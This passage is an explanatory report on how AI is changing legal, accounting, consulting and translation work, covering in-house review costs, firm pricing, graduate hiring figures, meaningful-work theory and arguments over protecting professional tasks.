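A company that regularly needs the same kind of legal work can hire its own lawyers, who are called in-house lawyers. This has a fixed yearly cost for salaries, supervision and systems, but each extra piece of work then costs less than it would at a law firm. The company saves money once it has enough work to cover the fixed cost:

minimum volume = yearly fixed cost ÷ (law firm's price per item − in-house cost per item)

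AI can raise or lower the number of contracts a company needs before reviewing them in-house saves money. Suppose a law firm charges $1,500 to review a contract, and in-house review costs $500 per contract plus $200,000 a year. In-house review is then cheaper above 200 contracts a year. If AI cuts the in-house costs to $250 per contract plus $150,000 a year, the threshold falls to 120. But law firms can use AI too. If their price drops to $900, the threshold rises to about 231, and some companies would save money by sending work back to them.

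The share of private-sector lawyers who work outside the legal services industry has hardly changed since 2019. Zhang and colleagues put it at 22.8% in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Most of the increase came between 2013 and 2016, and a 2013 change in how the census survey classified industries may have exaggerated it. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers, but the adoption data show only whether a business uses AI anywhere, not whether its legal department does.

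The authors suggest that AI may not yet be reliable enough to replace outside lawyers on complex work. This is plausible, and although some of their evidence comes from their own employer's benchmarks, they reach the same view using independent ones. The tools have also changed quickly. The best all-pass rate on *Legal Research Bench* rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October, while the employment data end in 2024.

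Employment is also a poor measure of how work is divided between in-house lawyers and law firms. If ten in-house lawyers use AI to do the work of twelve, they can take contracts away from a law firm without changing the share of lawyers who work in-house. As a rough check, law firms' inflation-adjusted revenue from business customers was 5.5% above its earlier trend in 2025, so companies had not withdrawn enough work to reduce firms' overall earnings from them.

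### Cheaper law firms

The third option is to move legal work to a cheaper firm. Standard rates are above $1,000 an hour at the most expensive firms and around $600 elsewhere, so moving a 100-hour matter from one to the other could save a client about $40,000. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms. In 2025, billable hours rose by 0.1% at 50 of the hundred largest American firms, while midsize firms reported growth of about 5% in the second half of the year.

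The largest firms nevertheless increased their revenue by 13%. Hours were flat and rates rose by about 9%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the growth. The rest may come from fees not based on hours, foreign offices, or differences between the samples, since the revenue figure covers all hundred firms and the hours figure covers only half of them.

Zhang and colleagues show that a firm can raise its prices even when clients have better alternatives, if clients differ in how much they care about price. The most price-sensitive clients leave first, so the firm has less to lose by charging the others more. In the simplest version of the model, the most profitable markup over cost is 1 divided by the average share of hours the firm would lose for each extra dollar on its rate.

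Suppose that raising a firm's hourly rate by $1 loses it 0.2% of the hours bought by loyal clients and 0.4% of those bought by price-sensitive clients. If the two groups buy the same number of hours, the average loss is 0.3%, and the most profitable markup is 1 ÷ 0.003, or $333. If cheaper firms use AI to win away some of this work, leaving price-sensitive clients with only a quarter of the firm's remaining hours, the average loss falls to 0.25% and the best markup rises to $400. With a cost of $600 an hour, the firm's rate goes from $933 to $1,000 even though it does less work. If the firm also adopts AI, its lower costs would reduce its rate, so the rate could end up higher or lower than before.

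Average rates can also rise without any client paying more. A firm that bills 600 hours at $1,200 and 400 hours at $800 averages $1,040 an hour. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, its average rises to $1,100, but its revenue falls by 15%. The largest firms' revenue grew in 2025, so losing cheap work can't be the whole explanation. They must also have charged more for similar work or replaced what they lost with more expensive work.

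The figures don't show whether AI contributed to either change. Companies were already sending routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI. Hours in tax and patent work, where AI scores relatively well on one benchmark, were falling before 2022, and specialties in which AI does better did not clearly lose more hours afterwards. The theory also assumes that clients who care least about price often forbid their lawyers to use AI, and Zhang and colleagues have no data on which clients forbid it.

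Some evidence suggests that cheaper firms are adopting AI more eagerly. Among 41 large firms, those whose associates rated AI integration highest earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for the lowest of the four rated groups. The ratings are associates' opinions and don't measure how much time the tools save.

Moving legal work to a cheaper firm affects lawyers' jobs differently from giving it to AI, because a 100-hour matter still provides 100 hours of work at the new firm, unless that firm uses AI to finish it faster. The work may go to different people, though. The largest firms pay the highest starting salaries, and with flat hours they have little reason to hire more juniors, however fast their revenue grows.

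## What has happened in accounting, consulting and translation?

Clients of accountants, consultants and translators, like those of lawyers, can now get written work from a machine. Translators have faced this change since the early 2010s. Comparing these professions with law helps to test three ideas about what drives displacement. A licence may keep unqualified people and software out of the work. Clients who can't judge quality may stay with a person they trust. A machine that produces everything the client buys, rather than part of it, may leave little for a person to do.

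### Accountants who use AI

Accounting is only partly licensed. In Britain, only registered auditors may sign off a company's statutory audit, but anyone may offer bookkeeping, which is where accountants have used generative AI most.

The main field study is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by the accounting professors Choi and Xie. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that use one company's AI software. The software assigns each transaction a category and a confidence score. About 10% of the accountants surveyed used AI every day, and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

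Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's summary of a working paper. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more time talking to clients and checking work. AI users also finished each month's accounts 7.5 days sooner, in about 14 days instead of 22, and logged more billable hours.

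The 3.5 hours a week saved on data entry would give an accountant time for about 10% more clients, not 55%. Some of the remaining difference may come from faster work on other tasks and from the extra billable hours. Some probably reflects who chose to use AI, since an accountant with many clients has more reason to buy a tool that saves time. Choi and Xie recognised this problem and planned an experiment with about 300 accountants. In the pilot, accountants randomly assigned to use AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence that AI speeds up the task, but it doesn't confirm the 55% figure.

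Murray (2025) explains in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that experienced accountants gained more from AI than juniors did. The experienced accountants stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while juniors were more likely to accept a doubtful answer. They also relied on AI more for simple sorting and less for accruals, which are income and costs that belong to one month although the money moves in another. In the 2023 legal trial, by contrast, the weaker students improved most. This may be because the tasks were different. GPT-4 gave weak writers a better draft, but accountants who use this software also have to notice which of its answers are wrong.

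Choi and Xie conclude that AI augments accountants. Their data come from people who had jobs and clients, so the data can't show how many accountants firms will need. If each accountant could serve 55% more clients, a firm with the same client list could do the work with 35% fewer people (1 − 1/1.55). Of the accountants surveyed, 37% were worried about job stability and 62% about AI's errors.

### Graduate recruitment at the Big Four

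Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four) are the largest accounting firms, and also sell consulting. The table shows how many graduates and school-leavers they hired in the UK. The 2026 figures come from Oman Observer's *Major accountancy firm plans 30% graduate hiring* and Harris-Davison's *PwC chief* (2026). The other figures come from Scottish Financial News' *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks* and Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025).

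| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| EY | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| KPMG | 1,399 | 942 | about 1,000 | no figure given |
| PwC | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,300 | about 1,300 |
| Total | 6,499 | 5,442 | about 5,400 | |

Deloitte's rise in 2025 may not be real, because the 2024 and 2025 figures come from different reports and one of those reports describes its hiring as steady. The total fell by 17% in two years, and nearly all of the fall came in 2024. Firms recruit months ahead, so they chose many of the 2024 recruits when generative AI was new to them. AI has improved greatly since then, yet the three firms that have given figures for 2026 have kept their intakes flat. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts should have grown as the tools got better. Grant Thornton, a smaller rival, has raised its intake by 30%,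 to 340.

The firms mostly blame the economy for their smaller intakes. Marco Amitrano, who runs PwC in the UK, wrote in 2025 that the firm's smaller intake reflected a slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making, though he also said that AI was reshaping roles (Fore, 2025, *PwC’s U.K. chief admits he’s cutting back entry-level jobs*). By October 2026 he was rejecting the claim that AI reduces the number of young people PwC hires, and he expected recruitment across the sector to rise again. A weak economy also cuts recruitment indirectly, because trainees who can't find a better job elsewhere stay longer after they qualify, which leaves the firm fewer places to fill (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*).

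By contrast, Paul Griggs, chief executive of PwC's American business, says the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Fore cites internal documents that set out a plan to cut American entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years. This plan fits the American payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations better than the flat British intakes do. But PwC advises clients on AI, so it has a commercial reason to present itself as a firm that AI has changed.

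Job advertisements fell much further than hiring. Advertisements for British accountancy graduates on the website Indeed were 44% lower in 2025 than in 2023, compared with 33% for all graduate jobs, so most of the fall was common to graduate jobs in general. Accountancy advertisements fell by about 16% relative to all graduate jobs (0.56 ÷ 0.67 = 0.84), and AI is only one possible reason for that. Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025) reports a survey of 155 large employers in which graduate hiring fell by 8% and apprentice hiring rose by 8%.

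The accountancy profession as a whole has not shrunk. *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the number of accountancy students in the UK and Ireland rose by 0.9% to 156,367 in 2025, after several years of decline, and that membership of the professional bodies rose by 2.5% to 418,986. Membership is an imperfect measure of employment because it counts people with a qualification, not the jobs they do.

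### Consulting

Consultants need no licence, and their clients often can't tell for years, if ever, whether the advice was good. In the best-known experiment on consultants' work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, those who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. According to Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026), the paper circulated in September 2023 and was published in a journal in March 2026. GPT-4 was several generations old by then.

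*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a later experiment with a similar design, found the same split. People with generative AI improved their quality scores on a document task by 17% and finished 34% faster. On a data task, their quality was 12% lower and they saved no significant time. These results reflect the technology's limits in 2023 and 2025, and the technology has since improved. By late 2025, the best model in OpenAI's GDPval comparison matched or beat a human expert in nearly half of its tests.

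Neither experiment shows whether consultancies need fewer people, and recent job cuts at consultancies are hard to attribute to AI. In September 2026 KPMG planned to cut about 200 jobs from its British advisory business, including some in AI and cybersecurity (Umesh, *KPMG plans to cut 200 advisory jobs in UK*, 2026). The firm told staff that it needed to "right-size" capacity, and it had put nearly 600 British jobs at risk six months earlier (The Irish Times, *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI*, 2026). The cuts to AI roles suggest that KPMG is more likely to be short of clients than to have automated its consultants' work.

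The Dutch arm of Deloitte provides better evidence of displacement. Its revenue grew by 1.4% in the year to 2026, while its average staff fell by 4.2%, from 7,328 full-time posts to 7,017, according to the Swedish report *Deloitte tappar hundratals unga* (Colliander, 2026). The youngest employees account for most of the fall, which Deloitte's annual report links to technology and offshoring. Revenue per post rose by about 6%, but this overstates the productivity gain because the Dutch count excludes the people who do the offshored work, and higher prices also raise revenue.

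Firms rarely publish what they charge for a project, so evidence on fees is mostly indirect. Deloitte's worldwide revenue reached a record $74.5 billion in the year to May 2026, but growth at constant exchange rates slowed from 4.8% to 3.8%. Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (2026) reports a sharper slowdown in technology consulting and suggests that AI is changing what clients ask for and how consultants deliver it. The slowdown could come from lower fees, fewer projects or both. Another explanation is that the pandemic gave consultancies a burst of demand and false hopes of double-digit growth (Ward-Brennan, *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*, 2026).

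Consultancies can also cut staff without cutting partners' pay. At PwC's combined business in the UK, the Middle East and the Channel Islands, headcount fell by about 6%, from 36,006 to 33,770, in the year to June 2025. Its British partners earned an average of £865,000, slightly more than the year before.

### Translation

Translators provide the clearest evidence that machines have taken work from an expert occupation. Google released its Translate app in 2010, so there are more than ten years of data. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared American areas with higher and lower use of Google Translate. Translator employment declined where use was higher. Demand for foreign language skills also fell in other jobs.

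The full study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 local labour markets. Simply comparing them could mislead, because an area with many immigrants might use Google Translate more and also need more translators. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in use caused by something unrelated to local demand for translators, and got the same result. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the study's estimate at about 28,000 fewer translator positions. These are mostly jobs that were never created.

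In translation, slower growth later became a decline. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, published by FT Chinese, reports that translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak and that their typical wages are consistently below those in the wider economy. It argues that a tool that is worse than a human specialist can still reduce demand for new work and make clients value that work less.

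Many translators now spend much of their time correcting machine drafts, which the industry calls post-editing. Suppose a translator earns $0.12 a word and translates 2,500 words a day, or $300. If an agency then offers $0.05 a word, 58% less, to correct machine output, the translator would have to correct 6,000 words a day to earn the same. At 4,500 words, daily pay would drop to $225, even though the translator would be getting through 80% more text.

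Clients can insist on lower rates because they know how fast the machine is. Something similar seems to happen in other freelance work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers on online platforms. Most of those who used generative AI expected it to shrink their market. The study concludes that when workers and clients have the same tools, prices come to be based on the faster time. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is. At large American law firms, by contrast, hourly rates rose by about 9% in 2025.

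Autor and Thompson argue that when an occupation loses its expert tasks, pay should fall but employment should grow, as happened with inventory clerks. For translators, both pay and employment have fallen. One likely reason is that machine translation is often good enough to use without correction, so much of the work disappears instead of passing to less expert translators.

### How the three occupations compare with law

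| | Law | Accounting | Consulting | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | For some work, depending on the country | For audits | None | Rarely |
| Can clients judge quality? | Seldom | Partly for bookkeeping, seldom for audits | Seldom | Only if they read both languages |
| What AI can produce | Research and drafts, but few complete pieces of work without an error | Much of the bookkeeping, little of an audit | Documents and some analysis | A complete translation |
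| Jobs | Record total in the US, fewer graduate hires | More members in the UK, but Big Four intake down 17% from 2023 to 2025 | Cuts at some large firms | US share of employment almost 20% below its peak |
| Pay | Median for new US lawyers in private practice down 3.1%, mainly because the mix of firms changed | Little evidence | Little evidence | Typical US wage below that of the whole economy |

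The table fits the idea that automating the whole product matters most. A tourist who wants to read a menu needs nothing more once a machine has translated it, while a company buying another still needs someone to negotiate after AI has read the leases. Clients' inability to judge quality has not protected translators. Someone who can't read Portuguese can't tell a good Portuguese translation from a mediocre one, so they may see no reason to pay more for the good one. Consulting clients also have trouble judging quality, but perhaps they also pay for a well-known firm to stand behind a decision.

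Licensing explains less of the pattern. Consultants don't need a licence, yet they have not lost work on the scale that translators have. Some work in law and accounting is licensed, but large firms in both have still hired fewer beginners. Licensing rules restrict who may sign an audit or appear in court, but they don't set how many trainees prepare the documents.

A licence can also come with a legal duty to buy the service, which has a different effect from the licence itself. Many companies must have an audit every year, whatever it costs, and this keeps auditors in business when money is short. But companies wouldn't buy more of these audits if the price fell. The elasticity of demand is therefore close to zero, and a tool that cut the hours per audit by 30% would reduce auditors' total hours by about 30%.

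### Why four cases can't show that licences protect jobs

The four occupations differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why translation has declined. Translation has no general licence, but it is also the occupation where a machine can supply the whole product, where software has been useful for longest, and where many people work freelance, with no employer to absorb a fall in work. Any of these could explain the decline. Three yes-or-no factors alone have eight possible combinations, and four occupations can cover at most half of them.

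Licensed work also tends to be difficult and to carry heavy liability. Murray reports that accountants hardly used AI for audits, tax strategy or valuation in 2025. Audits require a licence but valuation usually doesn't, so licensing can't be the only reason. Both require judgement, which may have been enough to keep accountants from using AI. If AI gets better at these tasks, accountants could use it more.

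The professions are also hard to compare because capable AI reached them at different times. Google Translate first slowed the growth of translators' jobs, and the number of translators fell markedly only in the past five years or so. Lawyers and accountants have had capable AI for about three years, and today's employment figures don't show whether their jobs are safer than translators' jobs or are at the stage translators had reached in the early 2010s. The figures also measure different things, since one is a record number of American legal jobs, another is a count of British accountants and another is a share of American employment.

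A fairer test of whether licences protect jobs would compare licensed and unlicensed work within the same firm. The Big Four sell both audits, which need a licence, and advice, which doesn't, and KPMG's cuts fell on advisory work. But they would probably have fallen there even without AI, because demand for advice had dropped after the pandemic while companies still had to buy audits. The best evidence would come from comparing places where the same task needs a licence in one but not the other. For example, anyone may give legal advice in England and Wales, but most American states restrict it to lawyers.

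## What makes professional work meaningful, and should professions protect it?

Software can take over the parts of a lawyer's job that made it worth doing, or it can take over the dull parts and leave a better job. Employment figures don't measure either change when the lawyer stays employed, but both matter in deciding whether lawyers and other professionals should try to keep work that a machine could do.

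### Five dimensions of meaningful work

Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, define meaningful work as work that people perceive as having worth, significance or a higher purpose. They also think it should actually be worthwhile as well as feel worthwhile. Their example of meaningless work is the task of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a rock uphill for ever. The work is boring and helps nobody, and he did not choose it.

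They combine two older theories into five dimensions:

- Task integrity is the chance to do a whole piece of work instead of a fragment.
- Skill cultivation and use is the chance to exercise varied abilities and develop new ones.
- Task significance is how far workers can see that their work benefits other people.
- Autonomy is freedom to decide how to do the work, without intrusive monitoring.
- Belongingness is a sense of connection with others through work.

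Junior lawyers at large firms often lacked some of these sources of meaning before AI. An associate who spends three weeks reading leases works on only a small part of the deal and may never meet the client. Jobs that use AI should be compared with the jobs people actually had, including the boring parts.

### How AI could change contract review

Bankins and Formosa distinguish three ways in which AI changes work. It can replace people on some tasks while they carry on with others, leave them "tending the machine", or amplify their work by helping them do their existing tasks better. Tending the machine can mean managing it, which involves coordinating its work, explaining its output and handling exceptions, or minding it, which involves labelling data or checking results one at a time.

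Suppose an associate must review 300 leases for a company that is buying a rival and report every clause that lets a landlord end a lease when the tenant's owner changes. The table applies the five dimensions to each kind of AI use.

| | AI replaces the reading | Associate manages the AI | Associate minds the AI | AI amplifies the associate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task integrity | Depends on what the associate does instead | Runs the review from instructions to report | Approves one clause at a time | Still does the whole review |
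| Skill | Grows only if the new work is harder | Learns to test the tool and resolve unusual leases | Narrows to spotting errors | Spends longer on the difficult leases |
| Significance | Falls if the new work seems minor | Affects the whole deal, but from further away | Hard to see, since the associate may not know what the checks are for | Rises as the client hears of more risks |
| Autonomy | Rises if the associate has a say in the change | Decides when to overrule the tool | Follows the software's queue | Decides when to use the tool |
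| Belongingness | Less contact with colleagues who shared the reading | More contact with technologists and other departments | Often works alone | Little change |

The same software could produce any of these jobs. A tool that flags clauses amplifies the work of an associate who reads the leases, then uses the flags to check for anything missed. If the firm instead gives the associate 3,000 flags to accept or reject, at half a minute each, the associate spends 25 hours minding the machine. Bankins and Formosa stress that when AI replaces a task, the effect depends heavily on what work employers give people afterwards. An associate who no longer reads leases gains if the new work is questioning the target company's managers, but loses if it is more filing.

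Overseeing automated systems can also make work less meaningful. Bankins and Formosa cite a study of metro drivers who moved to supervising driverless trains. The drivers had wider duties but no longer felt directly responsible for passengers' safety, and they found the work less significant. An associate who oversees the review of 3,000 contracts might feel similarly distant from any one client.

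Bankins and Formosa expect AI to mostly amplify the work of highly paid workers, while lower-paid workers do most of the minding of the machine. In a law firm, that could mean better jobs for senior associates and worse ones for paralegals. *Questioning producers and accepting consumers* (Walker, 2024), a thesis based on 21 legal professionals at two British commercial firms, instead distinguishes people who produce AI-based services, who questioned how the technology worked, from people who use them, who tended to accept it. Someone who must approve the output of a tool they don't understand is closer to minding the machine than managing it, whatever their job title.

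### How do lawyers feel about working with AI?

Lawyers now use AI routinely. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys reported using it at least once a week, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools. Most research on how lawyers feel about AI predates this rise.

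Bell and Rogers (2025) argue in *Becoming, Doing, Being* that the legal profession promises its members a particular identity. In return for long training and strict oversight, lawyers expect interesting work, a sense of mastery and a place in a respected community. Bell and Rogers draw on interview studies to ask whether AI weakens that promise. In one, Rodgers and Sako studied lawyers at large firms that had adopted a custom AI tool. Some resisted the tool because they were satisfied with how they worked and didn't trust it. Others worked to become skilled users and saw this as adding to their legal expertise, which they still needed to judge the output. Junior lawyers felt obliged to follow their immediate superiors' attitude to AI, so they had less control than their seniors over how it changed their jobs.

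For *AI and identity work*, Ahuja, Pemer and Mastio (2026) interviewed 42 patent attorneys and specialist staff at one firm. The attorneys disputed what a new AI tool did to their autonomy, made compromises to fit it into existing procedures, and found new ways of connecting with clients. They moved back and forth between these responses and did not settle on a new shared idea of what a patent attorney is. The interviews may be older than the publication date suggests, since Mastio and Ahuja had already written about the subject in *‘What a feeling!’ AI and identity challenges of Patent Attorneys in Australia* (2019).

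Seniority can affect how people respond to AI at work. Bell and Rogers describe a study by Strich and colleagues of loan consultants whose employer gave lending decisions to an AI system. Experienced consultants felt that the system had reduced them to data entry assistants after years of training. Junior consultants liked it because it let them do work previously reserved for senior staff. In a law firm, an associate and a partner might likewise disagree about whether an AI tool has improved the job.

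Lawyers in two other studies used technology heavily but had opposite experiences. Yao interviewed lawyers who worked through an online platform with fixed prices and little client contact, and who felt more like "waiters or customer service representatives" than professionals. Kronblad and Jensen interviewed lawyers at legal technology companies and new kinds of firm, who were proud of offering simpler and cheaper help to people whom traditional firms intimidated. Yao's interviewees had lost control over their work, while Kronblad and Jensen's had helped to redesign theirs. People who choose to join a technology company probably also like technology more than most lawyers do.

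*Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a systematic review, finds that some workers felt AI devalued their role when they handed it tasks central to their professional identity, while others redefined the role and saw the change as a chance to grow.

### Does working with AI reduce motivation?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on this question, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*. Their four online studies had 3,562 participants, who did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone. Others did both without help.

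In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants did better work with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without it. After they switched to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025). They also felt more in control after the switch.

The fall in motivation came from switching between working with AI and working without it. A lawyer who used AI all day might not experience it, but lawyers do switch, for instance when they draft a warranty with AI and then negotiate it by phone. The experiments are weaker evidence about long-term effects, because the tasks were short and did not affect the participants' careers.

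Other research suggests that people suffer most when AI leaves them a passive role. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a passive role in the early, creative stage of writing can lower both satisfaction and quality, and stronger writers may suffer more. Brookings, an American research institute, describes an experiment in which some participants saw work labelled as AI-made and others saw it labelled as human-made. Those who saw the AI label found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan of their own, a relative fall of 13%, which is large enough to matter to an employer.

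Working with AI can also make work more meaningful. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links collaboration with AI to higher engagement, partly because people found their work more meaningful and felt more confident in their creativity. Studies summarised in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* found that people got more satisfaction and meaning from work with AI when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. The law students in the 2023 Minnesota trial also enjoyed using GPT-4, though Bell and Rogers point out that using it for a few novel tasks is very different from using it indefinitely.

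### Does AI take the dull work?

Companies that sell AI to lawyers have long promised to free them from tedium, and for document review that was a good argument. Before a trial, junior lawyers and paralegals could spend months sorting documents into relevant, irrelevant and confidential. Bell and Rogers think that lawyers lost little when software took over much of this sorting, and that clients were glad to stop paying for it. An associate who spends a month interviewing witnesses instead of sorting documents has a better job on most of the five dimensions.

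Dull work can have uses that are easy to miss. Sinsheimer and Herring observed seven lawyers, six of them junior, and found that reviewing documents seemed to teach juniors to read quickly and with a purpose. Bell and Rogers add that lawyers may tire faster if every task is demanding.

AI takes some enjoyable work as well as dull work. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well. They then used the language model GPT-4o to produce similar ratings for 10,131 tasks across the economy. Workers tended to associate the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to work. Less exposed tasks depended more on emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships.

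The finding about creativity is the weakest, because it disappeared when the researchers used only the human ratings. The human and AI ratings agreed on the six other differences. The study also measured exposure from patents, which show what inventors hope to automate rather than what employers have automated. Still, its findings fit the legal benchmarks, in which AI does well at writing and research but nobody has properly tested it on client meetings. Someone who became a lawyer to write arguments has more to lose than someone who enjoys dealing with clients.

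Professionals seem to want both shorter hours and better work. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) asked them what they most valued from AI, and the answers split almost evenly between saving time and finding more meaning in their work. Of three possible futures, 52% preferred the one in which AI does the groundwork and people concentrate on judgement and relationships. But Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI system for lawyers called CoCounsel, offered only futures that involved extensive use of AI, so the survey can't show how many would have preferred less of it.

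### The argument for protecting professional work

The case for protecting professional work is that good work matters to the people who do it, independent judgement benefits the public, and someone must be accountable for decisions.

#### Good work matters to those who do it

Bankins and Formosa argue that the main ethical theories all give employers a reason to provide meaningful work. Followers of Kant value work that develops people's ability to reason and lets them use it to help others. Many virtue ethicists see meaningful work as part of living well, and utilitarians can point to evidence that it improves wellbeing.

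Bankins and Formosa accept that other considerations can outweigh this reason. Making a job less satisfying may be justified if it makes a service much more efficient, and some workers would happily trade interesting work for more money or free time. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* goes further and argues that even a life without paid work can be meaningful enough, although it lacks some sources of meaning.

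The claim to meaningful work also applies to everyone who works, so it gives professionals no special right to protection. A legal secretary has as much interest in a good job as an associate does. The claim is strongest against employers, who design jobs, and much weaker against clients. A tenant who needs help with an eviction has no duty to pay more to make a lawyer's work more interesting.

#### Independent judgement benefits the public

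A client may not want to hear that a claim is hopeless or a plan is illegal, but it helps everyone if the lawyer says so. Bell and Rogers describe a bargain in which the state gives a profession control over its own work in return for a promise of competence and ethical conduct. Professionals are supposed to have enough independence from commercial pressure to keep that promise. A chatbot that encourages a weak lawsuit gives its user none of this protection and may also waste the court's time.

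Judgement also has to be good to deserve protection, and independence doesn't guarantee that it is. Bell and Rogers discuss a study by Selten and colleagues, which found that police officers tended to trust AI advice when it matched their intuition and distrust it when it didn't, even when the advice would have corrected a mistake. In large firms, pressure to bill and to please important clients has also weakened lawyers' independence, apart from any effect of AI.

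In the Thomson Reuters survey, 48% of professionals feared that AI would harm the development of the next generation's judgement. If juniors can learn to judge legal work only by doing routine tasks first, that is an indirect reason to keep some of those tasks.

#### Someone must answer for decisions

When a missed clause costs a client millions, the client wants an explanation and compensation. A software company or an insurer could pay the compensation, but a licensed lawyer can also explain the decision, face a disciplinary hearing and lose the right to practise, none of which software can do.

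It is fair to hold people responsible for work only if they can control it. An associate who must approve 3,000 flags by Friday will take the blame for mistakes that nobody could reasonably catch in that time. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 47% of professionals said the individual bears final responsibility for errors in AI-assisted work. The company calls this answer unambiguous, although more than half of respondents did not give it.

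### Pasquale's case for professional control

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argues in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, and that professionals should lead in deciding how their fields use it. One of his reasons is that people disagree about what counts as good teaching, good care or a just settlement, so somebody has to decide what an AI system should be designed to achieve. If professionals don't, vendors and managers will, and they may favour whatever is cheap or easy to measure. For example, a law firm's finance department might judge a contract tool by how many leases it reads per hour, while an experienced associate would ask how many dangerous clauses it misses.

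The argument also relies on lawyers' duties. Bell and Rogers cite Pasquale for the view that lawyers work within relationships and under obligations to others. On this view, reading a lease for a client involves loyalty to the client as well as extracting information. Pasquale does not want to preserve every job and accepts that machines should take over some dangerous or degrading work.

This case is weakest where it relies on trusting the professions, which have an interest in the answer. Bell and Rogers note the argument that professions oppose technology even when it would widen access to their services. They also summarise *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2023), which studied how legal and accounting firms define and defend the line around professional work, a practice known as boundary work. Managers stressed what AI could not do,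 and sometimes relabelled tasks that it did well as routine and non-professional. These findings count against the fear that professions will cling to every task, but they also mean that firms can change the definition of "professional judgement" to suit themselves.

Control by the profession would not necessarily protect juniors either. Partners and senior members usually speak for a profession, and a partner may earn more by replacing associates' work than by preserving it. Associates would need a say themselves to protect the quality of their jobs.

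### The case against protection

In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that professions arose because people need expertise they don't have, and that society gave professionals special status in return for supplying it. If technology can supply the same expertise more widely and cheaply, the reason for this arrangement disappears. They do not deny that professionals enjoy their work, but they regard the work as a means to an end. Richard Susskind often points out that the law does not exist to give lawyers a living, just as illness does not exist to give doctors one.

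This is a strong reply to the claim about good work, since on this view an interest in doing a task does not create a right to keep it. It is less successful against the claims about judgement and responsibility, which concern what clients and the public receive. If a client needs an adviser who owes them loyalty, a machine that supplies only information meets just part of that need. The Susskinds can answer that many people have no such adviser now, and that for them the right comparison is between a machine and no help at all. Sartirana and Salvatore (2025), in *A blessing and a curse*, find both sides of this dispute in research on organisations, where AI could make services more accessible but threatens professionals' skills, autonomy and sense of belonging.

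#### Protection and price

Protection raises prices, which most hurts people who already go without lawyers. An invented example shows how much the form of protection matters. A hundred tenants each need a letter to a landlord. A lawyer charges $900 to write one and $150 to check one written by AI, while an unchecked AI letter costs $20. Letters that a lawyer writes or checks are good 95% of the time, compared with 80% for unchecked letters.

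| Rule | Price | Tenants who buy a letter | Good letters | Bad letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer must write it | $900 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| A lawyer must check it | $150 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| No lawyer required | $20 | 95 | 76 | 19 |

Removing the lawyer produces the most good letters but also by far the most bad ones. Assuming that a tenant with no letter is no better or worse off, requiring a check is the best rule if a bad letter does between about 1.2 and 19 times as much harm as a good letter does good. The lower limit is the value of h, the ratio of harm to benefit, at which 76 − 19h equals 57 − 3h. If the ratio is above 19, requiring a lawyer to write the letter is best, but its advantage is that most tenants then get no letter at all.

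Defenders of protection can reply that governments could pay for lawyers so that people don't have to rely on unchecked software. That would answer the objection if governments did it, but most legal needs of low-income Americans still go unmet. Defenders can also reply that price matters less in corporate work. But a large company can judge for itself whether a person needs to read the leases, so the public has less reason to insist that someone does.

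### Protecting a task or setting a standard

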